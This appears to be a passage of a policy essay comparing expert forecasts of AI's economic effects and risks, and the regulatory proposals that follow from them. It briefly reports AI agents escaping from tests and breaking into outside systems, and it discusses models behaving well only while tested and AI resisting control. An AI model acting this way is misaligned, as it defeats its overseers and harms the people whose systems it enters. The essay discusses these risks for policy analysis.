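At 3.5% a year an economy doubles in about 20 years, and at 5.3% in about 13. But no group's median was close to 30%, even for a world in which AI does most things better than people. The economists mostly attributed this to slow and uneven diffusion, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

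Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether economists give different forecasts because they expect different AI, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. They used each economist's low, middle and high forecasts to estimate how likely that person thought every growth rate was. Then they pooled these estimates and divided up the variance, a standard measure of spread:

total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

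They split each of these two parts again, into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement between them.

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Individual uncertainty about AI's progress | 4.9% | 5.0% |
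| Disagreement about AI's progress | 0.3% | 0.3% |

By this measure, economists disagree roughly fifty times as much about AI's economic effects as about its progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published forecasts. In twelve of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The other two model AI that eventually takes over all work, and they give annual growth of 18% and 30%. Much of that gap comes from assumptions about AI, but Cunningham's explanation is incomplete, because economists asked to assume AI that beats people at most tasks forecast growth of 3.5%, far below 18%. A published model also may not reflect what its author believes. Ege Erdil, lead author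 of the model behind the 30% figure, does not expect the United States to grow that fast over the next ten years.

The 0.3% is small mainly because these economists think AI's progress makes little difference to growth, so it is less decisive than it looks. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their medians imply that rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so an economist who moved from 6.7% to 20% would raise their expected growth rate by only 0.13 points. If the same economist thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same move would raise it by about 3.7 points. Disagreement about progress could therefore matter much more between these economists and, say, the AI Futures Project than among the economists themselves.

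The 16.1% also includes disagreements that have nothing to do with AI. Even in the slow scenario, the middle half of the economists' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 2.2%, presumably because economists disagree about things like immigration and trade. In the rapid scenario, the range was more than twice as wide, from 2.9 to 4.5%, so economists also disagree about AI's effects.

Karger and colleagues caution that their calculation may count some disagreements about AI as disagreements about economics, because each scenario combines progress in mental work, such as coding, with progress in physical work, such as robotics. One economist might picture rapid progress as excellent software and clumsy robots, while another pictures both working well. The researchers doubt this happened much, because when people's written answers departed from the scenarios, most did so in the same way, by assuming faster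 progress in mental tasks than in robotics.

The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, which economists disagreed about widely. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. Separating the two scenarios would probably shift about 2% of the total variance from effects to progress, but effects would still account for much more of it.

It is harder to tell whether respondents took the rapid scenario seriously. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks that it might happen, and that if it did, "things would go bananas". If a specialist can go two years without really considering the question, some economists may have read about superhuman AI and then forecast a slightly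 better version of the present. The survey's website also displayed past growth rates prominently, which Karger and colleagues say may have kept forecasts too close to those rates.

### Whether people who expect more also fear more

Growth forecasts are a poor guide to who is worried about AI. Some respondents thought social unrest or existential risk might hold growth down in the rapid scenario, so a very worried respondent can forecast low growth.

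The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks about AI's importance and danger separately. It measures importance on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, in which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In the spring of 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040 and the same chance of reaching level 9 or 10. They therefore thought AI was about as likely to be transformative in Karnofsky's demanding sense as to be only as important as electricity.

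The next table combines two Forecasting Research Institute reports, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the following round of questions. A "major harm event" is one in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

| Group | Average expected level by 2040 | Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 |
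|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.06 | 57.5% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 7.89 | 69.8% | 70% |
| Public | 7.25 | 42.0% | 35% |

The public expects AI to have the smallest effect and is the least hopeful, but it also gives the lowest chance of a major harm event. Superforecasters are the most hopeful and also the most confident that such an event will happen. These views are consistent, because a technology can cause serious accidents and still do far more good than harm.

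Expectations about when AGI will arrive also do not match expectations about how much AI will matter. The panel defined AGI as a system on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Yet superforecasters expected AI to matter slightly less by 2040 than experts did.

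Experts think faster progress is more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid by 2030. Optimists and pessimists both reasoned that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt.

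But expected progress can explain only part of the disagreement about risk. Suppose two people accept these medians, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other gives it 95%. If slow progress is the only alternative, their overall risk estimates will be 2.4% and 9.6%. That is a fourfold difference, but experts' estimates of extinction risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Most of that range must come from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do and whether people could stop it.

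AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Expert Opinion*, the median chance they gave to extremely bad outcomes was around 5%, but individual answers ranged from effectively zero to near-certainty. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that this kind of survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk.

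In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology.

The objection to treating AI researchers as prophets is sound, but its conclusion goes too far. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey also had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%), which would bring the total to as much as 10%.

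The same survey comes closest to showing how belief in powerful AI relates to fear of it. About half of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also much more likely to want companies to develop AI as quickly as possible, though the researchers who wanted this may not be the same ones who named existential risk or alignment.

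O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. A further 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. Opinions about AI's effect on work also differ both in how much change people expect and in whether they expect it to be good. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts these opinions into three camps: the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about ten years; the "excited", who expect it to create more opportunities than it destroys; and the "patient", who expect change to take decades.

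Surveys can also seem to disagree about danger because they define it differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years. LEAP's experts gave a catastrophe by 2030 only a 1% chance, even with rapid progress, but they were judging the chance that a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, would die. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* reports that the MIT experts were judging the chance of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

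Definitions explain only part of the difference. If the 18 MIT risks were independent, the 10% figures would imply an 85% chance that at least one would turn out catastrophic. LEAP's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of a major harm event by 2031, even though 50 deaths would be enough to count as one. The MIT risks surely overlap, and the 10% figures assume that nobody acts to reduce the risks. People may also give higher figures overall when a survey lists dangers one at a time.

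None of these surveys reports whether the people who expect the largest effects also give the highest probabilities of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute could probably work this out, because it asked the same panel both questions a few weeks apart, but its two summaries give figures only for whole groups.

### Base rates and trend lines

A common explanation for the disagreement is that each profession has its own forecasting habits. Economists tend to start from base rates (how often something has happened before). Income per person has grown by about 2% a year for so long that they have good reason to expect the same again. People who build AI see its test scores rise every few months and expect that to continue. Neither trend shows how AI progress will affect income growth.

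Ben Casselman of the *New York Times*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), gave a version of this explanation. He wrote that economists have often discussed AI with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness", while people in Silicon Valley took rapid change for granted.

Surveys suggest that professional habits do not explain most of the disagreement, because experts in the same field often disagree with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), disagreement between individual experts made up about half of all the variation in their forecasts. Karger and colleagues found much larger differences within groups than between them. When respondents took everything into account,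 every group's median forecast of growth to 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5%.

AI experts and economists differ in their long-run forecasts for the rapid scenario, with AI experts forecasting 5.3% growth and economists 3.5%. This fits the explanation, because base rates and trends give similar answers for the next few years but very different ones for an unprecedented world. But economists also disagree with each other most about that scenario. Their combined forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would exceed 8.4% around 2050. Not all economists are sceptical, either. A news summary listed alongside *What Economists Are Missing About AI* reports that more than 200 economists, including Nobel laureates, have warned that AI's impact could exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

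These samples may miss the people who disagree most. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had invited because they were well known. The length of the questionnaire, which took eight hours, may also have deterred the AI company employees with the most extreme expectations.

LEAP's early figures were also flawed. In its question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, LEAP asked people to predict how the panel itself would later judge the matter, rather than what would happen. The blogger titotal explained the mistake on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report.

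### Money, employers and dissent

The AI Now Institute and other critics distrust the industry's forecasts because excitement about AI attracts investment, and some evidence suggests that researchers' views depend on where they work. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of them named the environment as their main worry, compared with 2% of researchers in universities. But they were also more likely to name as their main worry two things that don't help a company sell AI: job losses (9% against 7%) and hype (7% against 4%).

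The AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues show a similar mixture. For the rapid scenario in 2050 they forecast faster growth than economists did, but a worse outcome for workers:

| Median forecast for 2050, if progress is rapid | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of output | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Only half of these experts worked in the industry, so the comparison is an imperfect test. Still, people slanting their answers to promote AI would be unlikely to predict that it would leave the typical household poorer than economists expect.

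Financial interest may have a stronger influence on executives. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts, including those of industry professionals, fall far short of AI company leaders' claims of imminent superintelligence. Those leaders have the most to gain from excited investors, but they have also seen unreleased models and might know more. A survey cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

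Financial motives make the dissent inside AI companies in the autumn of 2026 hard to explain. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of behaving irresponsibly with a technology that could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, though he considers today's models low-risk. In November, Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some expected to fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training altogether.

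Critics can answer that warning about a dangerous product also advertises it as powerful. That is plausible when a chief executive gives the warning shortly before raising money. It is much less plausible when employees say their company cannot safely sell its best model, because the company earns nothing from a model it can't release, and many employees own shares. If self-interest can explain confidence and alarm equally well, it does not explain much about either.

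The dissent is weaker evidence that the fears are correct. Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, so some of its staff probably held these views before they saw any secret models. Axios also could not say what share of employees agreed. Self-interest may better explain why people with such fears stay, though many of them think they can reduce the danger from inside.

### Failed predictions on both sides

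People who have seen many confident forecasts fail have good reason to doubt the next one. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is the standard example, and believers in rapid change have made other predictions that failed.

Recently, though, experts have more often underestimated what AI can do. In 2025, the median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. A 60% forecast allows for an early success, but anyone who thought success was likely within about a year would have given a higher probability.

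Something similar happened with METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, based on the hours a human expert would need. In April 2026 the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In early May, while the Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

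Forecasters have changed their views only a little. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts who answered both times raised AI's expected level on Silver's scale by 0.20, and superforecasters raised it by 0.39. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

Hinton misjudged how soon a new ability would change a profession, whereas the experts of 2025 misjudged how soon AI would gain new abilities. Both mistakes are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account and with the AI Futures Project's. Failed predictions like these may help explain how people came to hold their views, but they give neither side much reason to abandon them.

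### How the same fact can push people apart

In 2026 LEAP forecasters predicted when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they interpreted Anthropic's recent decision to withhold its Mythos model in opposite ways. Those who expected an early restriction took the decision as evidence that dangerous AI had arrived and governments would have to act. Those who expected a later one argued that companies were already restraining themselves, so governments would not need to act.

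Both groups could be reasoning correctly from what they already believed. Suppose two forecasters each see a 50% chance that a government will act by 2030. One thinks a company is twice as likely to withhold a model if a government is about to act than if none is, while the other thinks it is half as likely. If they learn that a company has withheld a model, the first should move to 67% and the second to 33%. More news of this kind would move their forecasts further apart.

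Beliefs about AI's dangers also tend to go together. A survey of 111 AI experts from universities, companies and safety research found two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and they expect a drive for self-preservation to emerge without anybody intending it. The two groups also differed on how soon anyone should build AGI. Even so, more than three quarters of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

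The researcher who ran the survey suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of the experts knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

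This is suggestive, but worried people probably already read more about safety, which would produce the same pattern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Participants' views hardly changed when they read a short text about AI risk during the survey, but this was a weak test because the reading took less than five minutes, and few people would give up a view of what AI is in that time.

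In a much longer exchange, reported in "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger and asked them to work out why. The concerned group, all specialists, gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. Here too, neither group had moved far towards the other by the end.

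## What each view recommends, and where they agree

In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that his government would encourage it. The next day, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. All three expect AI to have enormous effects, so their opposing policies depend on other beliefs, such as whether people can control the most capable systems and whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

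### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Helping a hospital replace its vulnerable computers, for example, builds resilience. They argue against relying on nonproliferation, which restricts who can build or obtain dangerous AI, for example by requiring a licence to release a model.

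They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to have AI-assisted security testing, and they want rewards for finding security flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. To prevent biological attacks, they want better screening of synthetic DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that the United States had a national policy on screening nucleic acids by late November 2026.

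Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject every restriction, but they want stronger justification for "extraordinary" interventions, which have some or all of three marks:

- They are precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect but have not yet seen.
- They limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal might misuse.
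- They bypass normal government, for example through emergency declarations or executive orders.

These marks have more to do with how a government acts than with how much it restricts. An act of Congress banning superintelligence would have only the first two. An executive order requiring companies to share their test results could have all three, though it would restrict companies far less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that nonproliferation would work. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and limiting their spread still took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and they think widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading for longer than that, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and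 even ordinary paid access to capable systems. It might then want similar powers over the next powerful digital technology.

They point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The episode is a good warning about overreach. But encryption mostly protects people, so it is a poor guide to how governments should treat a system that could help someone make a virus.

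Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice, because it requires Congress, many agencies and thousands of local organisations to act, and the American government is bad at coordinating such work. Restrictions are tempting partly because a president can impose them on a few companies. A country that chose resilience over restrictions and then failed to fund it would have the protection of neither.

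### Whether a few months are worth having

How much a delay of a few months helps depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in 1,000 hospitals' computers, and restrictions keep it from attackers for four months, the low end of the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open models lag. If half of the remaining hospitals fix the flaw each month, only about 63 will still be exposed when attackers get the model. If it takes a year for half of them to fix it, about 794 will be. The delay is much more useful if somebody has also paid for the repairs, so restrictions and resilience can work together.

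Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They say testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention. They object mainly to restrictions strict enough to keep abilities out of circulation for years.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that even six weeks is "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. This shows how far a short delay can set a company back, but not how much safer it makes anyone else.

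Irreversible harm is a better reason to restrict AI early, and the case for restricting a model is strongest when a single successful attack could kill millions. Winter and Bullock warn that some of AI's risks could be difficult or impossible to reverse, and that governments may take so long to build competent institutions that they miss the chance to act. A bank can restore its records after a cyberattack, but deaths from an engineered virus are permanent. Resilience includes prevention as well as recovery, and screening DNA orders could stop an attack before it happens. But if the screening failed once, better preparation for the next attack would not undo the deaths.

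### What Amodei asked for in 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, which require companies to publish their safety procedures and test results. Dario Amodei thought stricter laws would have been premature because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He had learned from Anthropic's own voluntary rules that unimportant requirements could easily take up 95% of the effort. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei said the risks had become clear enough for binding regulation. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws.

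Amodei would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test powerful AI systems for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release. A related framework from Anthropic would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

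Half of the framework is about resilience, and much of that half fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. But Anthropic admits there are fewer good ideas for making society resilient to a loss of control. For example, a hospital can install better software to keep out hackers, but it is much less clear how it should prepare for a misaligned AI that its staff trust.

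Narayanan and Kapoor had asked supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, because they expected demands for government power to keep growing. The June framework set limits by naming four dangers and excluding smaller developers, but in November Amodei asked for considerably more. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei also wants the government to be able to halt development temporarily, and wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait.

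Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of escalation. New evidence also emerged between the two essays, when AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. The November proposals reflect a different belief about where the danger starts. Blocking a release is enough if the main threat is a criminal using the finished product, but the rules would have to apply before release if a model could escape or speed up AI research while still inside the company.

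In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different kind of limit, in which companies would agree not to develop models beyond a common threshold until researchers are better at understanding and monitoring them. The threshold could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not say where to set it. Unlike a 90-day wait, which ends regardless of what researchers have learned, this limit could last for years.

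### Calls to pause or prohibit superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg reported in October 2025 (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). It would lift the ban only with broad scientific agreement and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the first signatories. The Future of Life Institute counts about 134,000 signatories.

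The bill from Sanders and Casar goes further because it would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, though Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

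The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* could also cause problems. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than the word's usual meaning. Depending on how officials read "broad range", the ban might cover models that companies already sell.

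Employees of the leading companies have made a more cautious request. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories include Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They want "the option to buy time", which someone could support without believing that a pause is necessary now.

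Others think the discussion is about the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and worries about authoritarians using AI. In this view, a ban on superintelligence would do nothing about the surveillance and automated warfare that existing systems make possible.

### The joint statement of November 2025

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published by the magazine Asterisk, lists eleven points on which the two sides agree. The other contributors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a third writer of *AI 2027*, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

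Both sides think AI will remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect AI to spread gradually and displaced workers to find other tasks. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the result would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor would count that as a failure of their view, so it is a clearer test of their thesis than any single model release.

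They agreed that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems, and that tests often miss misaligned behaviour. They advise people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to let today's AI control data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They support independent audits during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI's capabilities could be catastrophic, although only the *AI 2027* side expects self-improvement to be explosive.

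The two groups still disagree about how AI will develop and how to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years, and that strong AGI would have to learn slowly from the real world. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think AI will more likely than not automate its own research and reach superintelligence within about ten years. They also consider alignment essential for strong AGI, because they expect other methods of control to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in those other methods.

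The two sides do not appear to have revised the statement, though each has updated its own views. The *AI 2027* group has published new forecasts, such as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Narayanan and Kapoor have admitted that control will keep up only with enough investment. One shared prediction already looks doubtful, though their policy advice does not depend on it. Both sides thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI wrote proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. Although mathematics suits AI well, the proofs came more than two years before that date.

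### Five policies under two views

The table compares the normal-technology view with the view that superintelligence may arrive soon and be hard to control.

| Policy | If AI remains a normal technology | If superintelligence may come soon |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | Worth having | Worth having, but far from enough |
| Outside audits | Worth having | Worth having if they cover unreleased models |
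| Defence funding | Worth having, as the main protection | Worth having, mainly against misuse |
| Release licensing | Only as a short delay for the most dangerous abilities | Worth having, but it may come too late |
| Pause in frontier development | Not worth having | Worth having if rivals join and the risk falls |

Transparency rules impose little burden, and they help people find out which view is right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay made reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. On the superintelligence view, reports could also reveal that a company's AI had begun to speed up its own development. But a company can publish an honest report about a dangerous model and then keep training it, so people who expect superintelligence soon also need stronger measures.

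Audits would help under either view because companies sometimes neglect basic precautions. In September, six technology companies agreed to outside audits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but the agreement is voluntary. An auditor who sees only finished products could catch many ordinary faults. Someone worried about a takeover would want auditors present during training, and would trust a good result less, since a capable model might behave well only while being tested.

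Spending on defences is the easiest choice on the normal-technology view, because better hospital computers and DNA screening would be useful even if AI stopped improving. It is also valuable if superintelligence is near, because criminals could do great harm with weaker systems first. However, it would be a mistake to rely on these defences against a superintelligence that could find weaknesses no defender had thought of.

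Support for licensing depends more on beliefs about misuse than on beliefs about superintelligence. The government already has a voluntary process for developers to share models before release, which began with a June 2026 executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Someone who holds the normal-technology view could accept a mandatory version if defenders made good use of the delay. A permanent licensing system would be harder to justify on that view, because it would also keep useful tools from the public. The case for checking models in advance is stronger when their weights are open, because a government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A licence to release would come too late, though, if the danger begins inside the company.

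A pause makes sense only if the danger from advanced AI outweighs the harm of delaying medicines and other benefits. On the normal-technology view, governments could reduce most of the danger by funding defences, which would sacrifice less than a pause. On the superintelligence view, a pause is worthwhile if researchers can use the time to make AI safer and if competitors stop too. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that competitors catch up within months is a strong objection to one country pausing alone. It is weaker against an international pause, because competitors would have no newer model to copy. Sanders thinks America and China could agree to pause, as Reagan and Gorbachev reached an agreement on nuclear weapons, while Amodei considers a pause infeasible.
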